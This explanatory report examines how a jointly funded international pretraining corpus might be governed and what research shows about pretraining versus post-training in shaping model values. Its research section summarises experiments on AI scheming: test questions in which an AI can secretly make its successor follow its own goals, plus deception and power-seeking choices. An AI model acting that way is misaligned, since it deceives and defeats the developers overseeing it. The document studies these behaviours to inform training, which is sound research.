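# Governing a jointly funded international pretraining corpus as a lever on model values

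## What a shared pretraining corpus would be

A pretraining corpus is the body of text from which a language model first learns. It usually includes web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and public records, and for a large model it runs to trillions of words. Companies assemble most of the large ones and disclose little about their contents, though some universities and nonprofits publish theirs. Several countries would jointly fund a shared corpus and set up a governing body to decide what text it includes and in what proportions.

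Nobody appears to have built a jointly funded international pretraining corpus, though governments and nonprofits have built or proposed several things that resemble parts of one. Knowing how text gets into a model makes it easier to see which parts.

### From text to assistant

A model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With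 natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over trillions of predictions.

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, not on truth or decency. The model therefore picks up whatever helps it predict, including grammar, facts, and the ways people argue, flatter and pass judgement.

Towards the end of pretraining, many developers add midtraining, a short stage that uses a smaller, selected set of data such as textbooks or worked mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations and preference judgements, in which people or other models mark the better of two answers. A shared corpus would supply data for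 pretraining and perhaps midtraining. Whoever builds the assistant would still control post-training, and much of the doubt about the proposal comes from this.

### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a regional newspaper in Kenya publishes a Swahili article about a court case in which two daughters claim a share of their late father's land, and readers argue about it in the comments.

A crawler first has to find the article. Crawlers are programs that follow links across the web and save a copy of each page they reach. Many developers start from the free archive of pages crawled by the Common Crawl Foundation, a nonprofit. The crawler will miss the article if nothing links to it, if the newspaper's site refuses crawlers, or if it crawls other pages instead. According to the OECD's *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, websites are increasingly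 putting up technical and contractual barriers, and claimants have filed more than 50 copyright and data protection lawsuits worldwide. Crawlers also only find what is on the open web, so they will miss the village elders' discussion of the same case if it took place on the radio or in a messaging group.

The next step is text extraction. The saved copy contains menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and an extraction program tries to keep the article and remove the rest. A software setting determines whether it keeps the comments. Ordinary people's disagreement appears there rather than in the article, which gives the court's reasoning, so the setting changes what a model could learn about Kenyan opinion on inheritance.

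A language classifier then predicts the page's language and gives a confidence score, and pages that score below some threshold are removed. A Swahili article that uses English legal terms and has Nairobi slang in its comments could easily score lower than a page of plain English prose.

Removal of duplicates follows. Newspapers reprint each other, and a corpus with forty copies of one story teaches the model that story forty times. A common way to measure the overlap between two pages, A and B, is to cut each into short overlapping runs of words and compute

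J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs that both pages contain, divided by the number of different runs in the two pages taken together. If two versions of the land story share 800 runs out of 1,000, J is 0.8, and a program with a threshold of 0.75 keeps just one of them. (Nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair, so in practice developers compare short numerical fingerprints that estimate J.)

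The surviving copy then goes through filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents from a corpus. Some rules are crude and remove any document that is too short, repeats too many lines, or contains too many words from a blocklist. Classifiers score a page for "quality", often by how closely it resembles text chosen as a good example. If the good examples were encyclopaedia entries and school materials, a news report with angry comments will score badly, however valuable it is as a record of what people think.

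Last comes the weighting in the mixture, the proportions in which languages, subjects and sources are fed to a model in training. Take a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with 5 billion in Swahili, a share of 0.05 percent. If the deciders want Swahili to make up 0.5 percent of a training run of 10 trillion tokens, the run needs 50 billion Swahili tokens, and the model will see the land story about ten times. This is upsampling: showing a model some kind of text more often than its natural share of the corpus. The mixture also enters the mathematics directly. With several sources, the penalty that training drives down is

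L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where each L is the average loss on one source and each w is that source's share of the tokens in the run. Whoever sets the mixture is setting the weights in the thing the model optimises.

Most of the work of building a corpus is engineering, which a governing body could leave to engineers, but three decisions need the backing of someone with authority. Inclusion means choosing what to gather: which sites to crawl, which archives and broadcasters to approach, and whether to pay for transcripts of radio discussions. Balance means choosing the proportions. Exclusion means choosing what to remove and on what grounds. These decisions are not cleanly separate from engineering. An engineer who raises the language threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, excludes a good deal of mixed-language text, possibly without thinking of it as a decision. At present, a developer's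 own staff make all three decisions, largely by what raises the model's test scores.

### Two kinds of model values

Model values are the positions and priorities a model shows when a question calls for judgement as well as fact. The question of when Kenya adopted its present constitution has a factual answer, 2010, but a model asked whether daughters should inherit land on the same terms as sons will show something of its values, even if it answers with a careful list of what different people believe. This definition covers what a model does and leaves open whether it believes or wants anything.

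Some of these values concern how an AI should conduct itself, such as whether it tells users the truth, including about what it does not know, and whether it accepts correction from the people responsible for it or works around them. Others are political, moral and cultural positions on matters such as inheritance, abortion, religion, children's duties to their parents, and the ownership of a disputed island.

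The difference matters for a body made up of states. Governments that disagree about inheritance or religion still have reason to want honest models that accept correction, so conduct is a more promising basis for a common policy. But conduct is also political, because states may all want a model that accepts correction and still disagree about whose correction it should accept. They may also disagree about honesty. If one member denies a massacre, its neighbours will regard a model's honesty about it as a matter of conduct, while that member will regard it as a hostile political position.

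### What exists and what people have proposed

The best-known global proposal is the "global AI data framework", the sixth of seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the Secretary-General convened in 2023. It expresses concern about "missing" data, the lack of usable text about large parts of the world, and about the resulting bias in AI systems. The framework would set out definitions and principles for governing training data, establish common standards for recording where the data came from and how developers use it, and create ways to exchange data: data trusts, marketplaces for anonymised data, and model agreements for access across borders.

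All of this concerns the terms on which other people hold and trade data. Nobody in the scheme would assemble a corpus, so nobody would have to decide how much Swahili goes into it. A different recommendation, the global fund for AI, comes a little closer. The fund would take public and private contributions under an independent governance structure and pay for, among other things, a repository of models and curated data sets. Those data sets would serve the UN's development goals. A collection on crop disease or maternal health would be useful, but it would fall far short of the trillions of tokens that pretraining takes.

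Governments then took up some of the report's proposals more fully than others. On 22 September 2024, three days after the report was published, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In draft slides on the outcome, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI identified firm commitments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and a request for voluntary financing options that would take its idea of a fund into account. On data, it found a call for countries to cooperate on representative, high-quality data sets, plus some references that "need to be worked on". The dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 with representatives of more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

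Paragraph 48 of the Compact, reproduced in *Interoperable data governance* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group for a dialogue on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". The group has 27 state members and 27 from outside government, an equal split that is a precedent for a governing body's council. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, listed the group's eighth meeting for 4 and 5 November 2026, and the meetings are meant to produce a progress report for the General Assembly. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Submission to the CSTD 30 Request for inputs* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting on a data commons, held to support the group. The group's mandate is limited to discussion and recommendations, and it has no corpus to govern.

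Current AI, a nonprofit launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, has the money that the UN process lacks. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) describes the group's purpose as creating "public goods" in AI. The launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (Current AI, 2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations, and a donor group, AI Collaborative. It separately lists nine partner countries, including Chile, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Germany. One of Current AI's three areas of work is data, where it aims to widen access to "locally relevant" data sets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July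 2026 France had put in €100 million, total commitments had passed $400 million, and the group hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

Current AI has started with a chatbot, at the opposite end of the process from a corpus. Contributors built the experimental Alpha Chat, its first product, in seven weeks as the first step of a 12-month effort to assemble a complete AI product from open-source parts. The chatbot runs on Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, according to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, published by EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne that helped develop the model. Current AI chose Apertus partly because the origin of its data is known, so it plainly cares what goes into a corpus. It has also mapped existing open-source AI, covering 421 products in detail, 50 of them data sets, as summarised in Willison's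 *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026). Its budget and list of countries probably make Current AI the closest thing a shared corpus has to a founder. However, it is a nonprofit with one government among its core partners, and its member countries have no shared text to vote on.

AI Commons' *Global Data Pledge* invites governments, libraries, archives, publishers and rightsholders' groups to make either or both of two promises. Under "availability", a signatory publishes its accessible holdings in bulk, in formats that allow lawful AI training, with a record of where they came from. Under "reciprocity", a signatory attaches machine-readable terms to its holdings so that some of the value flows back to the communities that produced the material. The campaign was seeking 20 institutional pledges by 7 July 2026, ahead of a launch planned for that month.

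The pledge would help make a shared corpus more inclusive, since a Kenyan broadcaster that signed could hand over radio transcripts that no crawler can reach. AI Commons also plans to route suitable material into a common data set. But the pledge doesn't provide a way for states to fund the result jointly or decide how much of each kind of material it should contain. A collection built from voluntary gifts will lean towards those with well-catalogued archives and lawyers to clear them, and somebody would have to correct for that.

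The fourth initiative is European and concerns web crawling. On 6 October 2026, at a summit in Berlin, six organisations agreed the text of a declaration, Web Data for European Public AI. According to *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026), 24 organisations had signed it by early December. They include the developers of the European models Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, along with Wikimedia Deutschland and several companies. Common Crawl supports the text as an observer. The signatories want public authorities to treat the crawling, storage and indexing of the web as public infrastructure, like satellite navigation. They object that Europe is spending tens of billions of euros on computers and models that depend on web data it neither governs nor funds.

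A pilot already exists. OpenWebSearch.EU's *Boosting digital sovereignty and competitiveness through a European Web Data Infrastructure* describes an EU-funded web index that grows daily and is open for testing under research conditions. The declaration ranks its four principles, and where two conflict, the earlier one prevails. But signing it creates no financial or legal obligation, and its signatories are organisations, not states, from seven EU countries and Switzerland. Public crawling would settle only the first step in building a corpus. Each developer would still decide how to extract, filter and mix the text.

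Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-based data set governance for AI*, set out six principles for governing such a collection, including documentation of sources, respect for the choices of the people whose work or data is in it, and a trusted institution to look after it with the communities concerned. They distinguish data sets that are commons because their contents come from shared works such as Wikipedia from data sets that people govern in common even though many of the contents belong to someone. A corpus that spans the world's languages would almost have to be the second kind. As evidence that people can build commons-based data sets, they cite BigScience, an international research collaboration that made its own multilingual corpus. Others have suggested a public data trust, which would hold training data on the public's behalf and set terms for developers. Neither BigScience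 nor the proposed trust is a body that states jointly fund and govern.

### Why the corpus might be a lever, and why it might be a weak one

A government that cares about model values might spend money on text partly because a base model has nothing else to learn from. If hardly any of the text about Kenyan inheritance comes from Kenya, what the model first learns about the subject will come mostly from foreigners. One decision about a corpus can also affect many models, because developers can all train on the same release, a dated and fixed version of the corpus. Text also has a diplomatic advantage over most other parts of an AI system. Officials from two hostile countries can open the same corpus, search it, count what is there and argue about a particular document, but they can't examine the internal numbers of a finished model in this way.

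There are serious doubts, though, about whether a shared corpus would change models' values. Post-training comes later and directly targets how the assistant answers, so a company may be able to undo in a few weeks what the governing body spent years negotiating. The case for the project depends heavily on existing experiments that test how much of a corpus's influence on values survives post-training. A developer can also change the corpus's mixture, add ten times as much text of its own, or ignore the corpus, and the companies with the strongest models have the least need of free data.

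Poorer members may also lack the computing power to train models on the corpus. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted in 2024 that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models. A country in that position could pay its share, get the amount of Swahili it wanted in the mixture, and then have to wait for a developer elsewhere to train a model on it.

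## How far the corpus shapes a model's values

Researchers can test whether the corpus still affects an assistant after post-training. They pretrain two models on text that differs in one respect, give both the same post-training, and check whether the models still differ. Few people have run this experiment because pretraining is expensive, so much of the evidence comes from cheaper experiments on slightly different questions.

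### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closest to running this experiment. It tested whether a model trained on a lot of writing about badly behaved AI will behave badly itself. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. That is small by current standards, but each run still took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip.

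The main comparison involves four models that differ only in what their training text contained about AI:

- The baseline model got ordinary web text.
- The filtered model got the same text after a blocklist had taken out most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data.
- The negative-text model got ordinary web text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and take the harmful option.
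- The positive-text model got ordinary web text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AI systems face such decisions and act well.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The researchers asked each model 4,174 questions. Every question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them harmful but advantageous to the AI. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers had none written for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect spread to them.

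Tice and colleagues also trained versions that met the synthetic text only late, either in midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. These are the shares of harmful choices for the base models, before any post-training:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative text throughout | 51% | 40% |
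| Positive text throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Negative text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Positive text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
| Negative text in the extra stage only | 74% | 68% |
| Positive text in the extra stage only | 1% | 1% |

Positive text had a far larger effect than filtering. It worked almost as well on questions that had no matching documents, so the models weren't simply recalling answers. Negative text throughout training made little difference.

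The baseline figure needs some care. A model that chose at random would take the harmful action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, and the baseline model had the strongest tendency of the group to favour one position. A score of 45 percent therefore looks more like the absence of a disposition than a bad one, and the positive documents may have worked mainly by supplying an answer where the model had none. (The filtered model doesn't fit this reading neatly. It had even less to go on and still did better than the baseline.)

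All four models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline assistant chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time and the positive-text assistant 9 percent. This 25-point gap is the best available evidence that what a governing body puts into a corpus could still affect an assistant's behavior after post-training.

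When the prompt had no such standing instruction, the negative-text model unexpectedly did better than the baseline after post-training, making harmful choices 27 percent of the time against 35 percent. Drawing on earlier work, Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to plenty of bad behaviour gives post-training a clearer target. But when the negative text came only in midtraining, the finished model stayed worse than the baseline, at 45 percent. The same kind of document can apparently help or harm depending on when it appears in training, and nobody has a good explanation yet. This is one reason to be careful about removing unpleasant material from a corpus.

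Timing also affects how much text a governing body would need. The late versions got most of the benefit with about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of what the full version used. After post-training, the model with positive text throughout made harmful choices 13 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the model with positive text only in the extra stage. A governing body might conclude that it should write a small midtraining set and spend less time arguing over trillions of tokens. But negative text added late worsens a model's choices as strongly as positive text improves them, and developers control the late stages.

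The experiment was limited to small, English-only models, one training run per condition, and two-option questions that look little like real use. The post-training was lighter than what large companies do and included no reinforcement learning. Probably the most important limit for this purpose is that the post-training wasn't really aimed at correcting what the researchers measured. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking.

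The effect was also narrow. Scores on a general personality test barely changed. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes situations. Generally wholesome text may therefore have little effect. Positive text also lowered the finished models' average score across seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

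### State-scripted news in the training data

Those researchers planted their documents, but Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for political text that was already in the training data. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), reports six studies, five of them on China. They concentrated on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected. Their sample had 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

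The first study compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. It counted two documents as a match if they shared enough runs of five words. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were spread across the web, so a corpus that blocked those sites would still contain most of this text.

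Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages. Each version then got the same post-training, in English. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's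 almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change.

The other two sets moved the answers in the same direction, but less. After training on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked each version of the model whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages said it is. The version trained on scripted news denied it and described China as a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in English, in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean; the last two share some written characters with Chinese.

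The 6,400 articles had a large effect on this model, but the setting was favourable. Llama 2's earlier training data included hardly any Chinese text to offset the articles, and the articles came last, when new text has the most influence. The researchers say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, though they got similar results with Llama 3.1.

The next two studies put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, on other questions. When an AI model judged the answers, the difference between languages was larger for bigger models, with 84.0 percent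 for GPT-4o and 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language. For countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the country when prompted in its own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more favourable in English. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat some of the work with newer models.

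Only the third study shows training text causing a change in answers. The first two just establish that the text is in the data. The comparisons between Chinese and English prompts show that the language of the prompt changes the answer, but Chinese writing may be more favorable to China than English writing is, even without state propaganda. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that media control explains all six better than anything else. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models remains unknown.

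They also report one comparison that suggests that developers influence a model's values. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the prompts. The two models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two stages, but the gap is larger than any that came from switching languages.

### The case that post-training decides

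Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that the bias comes from the developers. They tested seven pairs of open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each pair consists of a base model and the assistant the same developer made from it. They described incidents between two countries and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. In one incident, a country shoots down a military aircraft in its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate.

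They varied which country played which role, and also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A real preference should reverse the answer, so they kept only the 31 scenarios out of 79 where the reversal happened reliably. Their measure is the difference in log-odds,

b = log P(A) − log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two countries. Zero is neutral, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

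The Chinese company Alibaba pretrained the base model of Qwen 2.5 mainly on Chinese text, but that model scored −0.15 for favouring China, too close to zero to tell from neutral. After post-training, the finished assistant scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. This suggests that Chinese text alone does not make a model favour China. Post-training also moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

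Qwen's preference fell by about half but persisted when the model was instructed to answer as neutrally as possible. It also extended to invented countries. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and marked down the English-sounding "Bretherland".

The evidence for the general claim is weaker than the evidence for Qwen. Six of the seven developers moved in the expected direction, which would happen fairly often by chance (p = 0.125 on the simplest test), and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. When the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, Qwen's score fell to +0.84. Bladon and Bent also concede that they can't tell whether post-training installs a bias or reveals an existing one. A base model might lean one way without showing it in a multiple-choice question.

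Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case in *Value Drifts* because they changed the post-training themselves. They started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At each step, GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

The first part of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example conversations. The researchers compared two popular sets of examples, WildChat, which collects real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which consists of synthetic tasks. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete within the first 9 percent of the training steps. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, and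 that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The makers of these sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular interest in immigration, but 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

The later part of post-training, which uses preference judgements, usually changed the probabilities by less than 0.2 with two standard datasets. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets tend to share the same opinion and differ in style, so they do little to change the model's position. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with opposing opinions, one method raised support on immigration by 0.53. They conclude that fine-tuning sets a model's values, but they compared one part of post-training with another and, in a footnote, left the role of pretraining to future work.

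In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a later training stage can undo an earlier preference. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and tried five sequences of post-training methods on three base models.

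One test used 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to an even split. A developer therefore needs only a modest set of examples to reverse early training, which is bad news for anyone hoping its effects will last.

Other methods were less thorough. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left models close to where they started when the pairs were balanced. Some training sequences that included a form of reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance from certain starting points.

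A third source of values is training examples written by another model. Liu and colleagues used politically slanted models to answer ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the slant, though the tasks contained no opinion questions. A developer that uses another company's model to write its training examples may therefore import values that neither it nor the governing body chose.

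### What post-training leaves behind

The same experiments suggest that the first stage of training affects how firmly a model holds its political leaning. Liu and colleagues compared models that had reached similar leanings by different routes, and tried to change their answers. In one test, they told each model to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. This flipped 39 percent of answers from models that had gone from neutral to Democratic, and 14 percent from models that had been Democratic from the first stage.

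Another test partly reversed the last training stage's changes to the model's weights. This flipped 59 percent of answers in models trained to be Republican and then Democratic, and 1 percent in models trained to be Democratic in both stages. Both stages were post-training, so the result applies to pretraining only by analogy. It suggests that an assistant's values are more stable when earlier training favored the same values.

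Evidence on pretraining itself is more limited. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and others, which found that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. This effect seems to grow with model size and the amount of data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that behaviour consistent with pretraining may persist because post-training does not select against it. The passage that makes this argument does not test it.

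*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the political leanings of the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 84 unfinished sentences. Given "Medicare for All would", the base model completed the sentence with a prediction of disaster for the American people, while the finished model described the policy. Tam also measured each model's internal state along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. The base model's scores covered a range more than four times as wide as the finished model's.

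Tam then shifted both models' internal states towards partisan content. The base model's text became more partisan, while the finished model's stayed balanced. But in earlier work, shifting the finished model along the whole partisan direction had reversed its stance on some issues. She concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output.

The title claims slightly more than the evidence supports. A model can use information about American politics to tell a Republican tweet from a Democratic one without favoring either party. The direction also came from the finished model, so the base model's scores along it don't have a clear partisan meaning. The evidence covers only one model of one size. The result is still a useful warning that balanced answers in a test don't prove that post-training has removed what the model learned in pretraining.

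Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and classified the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They then asked the models for their positions on 239 statements from European voting guides. The average correlation between the stances in the data and the models' positions was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. In OLMo 3, the one family with public data for every training stage, the correlation was already about 0.91 for the base model and rose to 0.96 after fine-tuning.

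The study's design makes this weak evidence for the corpus's influence, even though it looks strong. The pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The post-training data also lean left, and more heavily, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data. Each correlation is also based on only eight data points.

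The study does establish that OLMo 3 had recognisable political leanings before any post-training. It also shows that three teams who cleaned and filtered their text in their own ways ended up with nearly the same political profile. This suggests that a governing body won't shift that profile much through ordinary cleaning.

### Whether the two sides conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each group of researchers changed:

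| Study | What differed between the models | What stayed the same | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining text | Post-training | AI conduct |
| Waight and colleagues, third study | Added pretraining text | Post-training | Views of China's government |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Post-training data and methods | Base model | Social and political issues |
| Liu and colleagues | Post-training data and methods | Base model | American survey opinions |
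| Bladon and Bent | Before or after post-training | Developer | Disputes between countries |
| Tam | Before or after post-training | Developer | American party politics |

In separate studies, researchers have found that changing the pretraining text affects a model's values and that changing post-training does too. To determine which matters more, someone would have to train several base models on different corpora and put each through several kinds of post-training, light and heavy, which none of these researchers did. Most of the compute would go to the base models, since pretraining takes much more than post-training. Each base model would take 20,000 chip-hours at the size Tice and colleagues used.

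One theory would account for both sets of results. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a proposal by Marks and others that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects one and refines it into the assistant. Fine-tuning would then work so fast because it mostly selects from characters the model has already learned. The corpus would still matter because post-training would have trouble selecting a character the model had not seen in pretraining.

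The influence of the corpus also depends on the kind of value. Post-training strongly affects a model's views on immigration because example conversations contain many opinions, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. The examples in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment included little about an AI deceiving its developers, and the effect of the corpus on that behavior survived post-training. A reasonable guess is that the corpus determines the values that post-training doesn't address. If so, the corpus may have less influence on AI conduct as developers write better examples about it, and large companies already put far more effort into this than the researchers in that experiment did.

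The effect also varies with language. In the Llama 2 experiment, the post-training was in English and the effect was strongest in Chinese. Bladon and Bent report most of their results for English prompts, but when they switched to Chinese, all seven of their base models moved towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Most of the shifts are small, and two of the seven readings are unreliable, but they appear before any post-training and fit what Waight and colleagues would predict. The finished assistants didn't show a reliably larger shift than the base models.

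Only the neutral Qwen base model remains hard to reconcile with the other findings. Alibaba's corpus almost certainly contained plenty of state-coordinated news, and a small amount of such news had a large effect in the Llama 2 experiment. The difference may come from the questions asked. Scripted news is mostly about China's leaders and institutions, which Waight and colleagues asked about. Bladon and Bent asked about hypothetical incidents and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where a difference would be most likely to show. The effect may also fade in a model trained on a great deal of other Chinese text, in which case a corpus's size and variety would protect it to some degree. The existing data aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

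### What a governing body can expect

A governing body has reason to expect that text about AI systems acting well will shift a base model's conduct, and that some of the shift will survive light post-training. The text would have to deal with specific difficult situations, and someone would have to write most of it. One percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, twice the Swahili allowance in the earlier example. The late-stage results suggest that far less would be enough, but nobody knows whether the effect depends on the text's share of the corpus or its absolute amount, or whether it holds in models many times larger.

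The body governing the corpus shouldn't expect to fix a model's political positions against the wishes of the company that builds the assistant. A few thousand example conversations can change a model's answers on a contested question, and a company can choose those conversations for its own reasons or without noticing their effect. Members who join hoping that every model trained on the corpus will give answers that favor their side in a territorial dispute will be disappointed.

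The corpus is likely to matter more on questions that developers' post-training examples barely cover. Suppose someone asks in Swahili whether daughters should inherit land on the same terms as sons. A company's examples may well include English conversations about equality, which will have some influence. They are much less likely to cover Kenyan land disputes, so the arguments the assistant knows, and the people it treats as having a say, will come mostly from pretraining. No study here tests this case directly. The closest is the Llama 2 experiment, where English post-training left a clear difference in Chinese.

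A governing body would also influence a model's values if it left web text as it is. CulturaX is an ordinary cleaned web dataset, yet for some political names, up to a quarter of its Chinese documents overlap with state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. A government that supplies most of the available text in its national language would meet all of these conditions. A single member could therefore most easily capture a shared corpus in the languages where the corpus could do the most good.

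## Who holds the data, who pays and who votes

A government that supplies most of the text in its own language could fill that part of a shared corpus with its own version of events. The other members' ability to detect and stop this depends partly on where the text is stored and partly on how votes are divided. The founders have to settle both before collecting any text, because changing either later will be hard if the members who benefited from the original arrangement must agree.

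### One corpus or many collections

The simplest plan is to put all the text in one place under one governing body. Removing duplicates requires comparing the national collections, since the same news agency story may appear in thirty of them. Staff with access to all the text can do this, and can also check how much of the Swahili text repeats government scripts, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* that a central repository also stays the same over time. Two researchers who use it therefore know they have the same data.

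They still reject a central repository because whoever runs it has full say over how people use the data, while those who wrote the text or appear in it usually can't see the decisions or challenge them. Staff in one office also miss things that people near the source would know. For a body made up of states, the repository's location is a further problem, because the host country's courts could order the removal of material that every other member wants to keep.

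Jernite and colleagues designed their alternative for BigScience, which then had more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. It splits the work among several parties, and the Kenyan land case from earlier shows how they would fit together. The newspaper owns the article and the two daughters have privacy rights over what it reveals, so they are all rights-holders. The newspaper, or an archive with its back issues, is the data provider, which supplies the text. A data host, perhaps a university library in Nairobi, stores and serves it. A data modeller is a developer that wants to train on it. All of them send representatives to a stewardship organisation, which drafts standard licences and maintains shared software with help from lawyers and advocacy groups.

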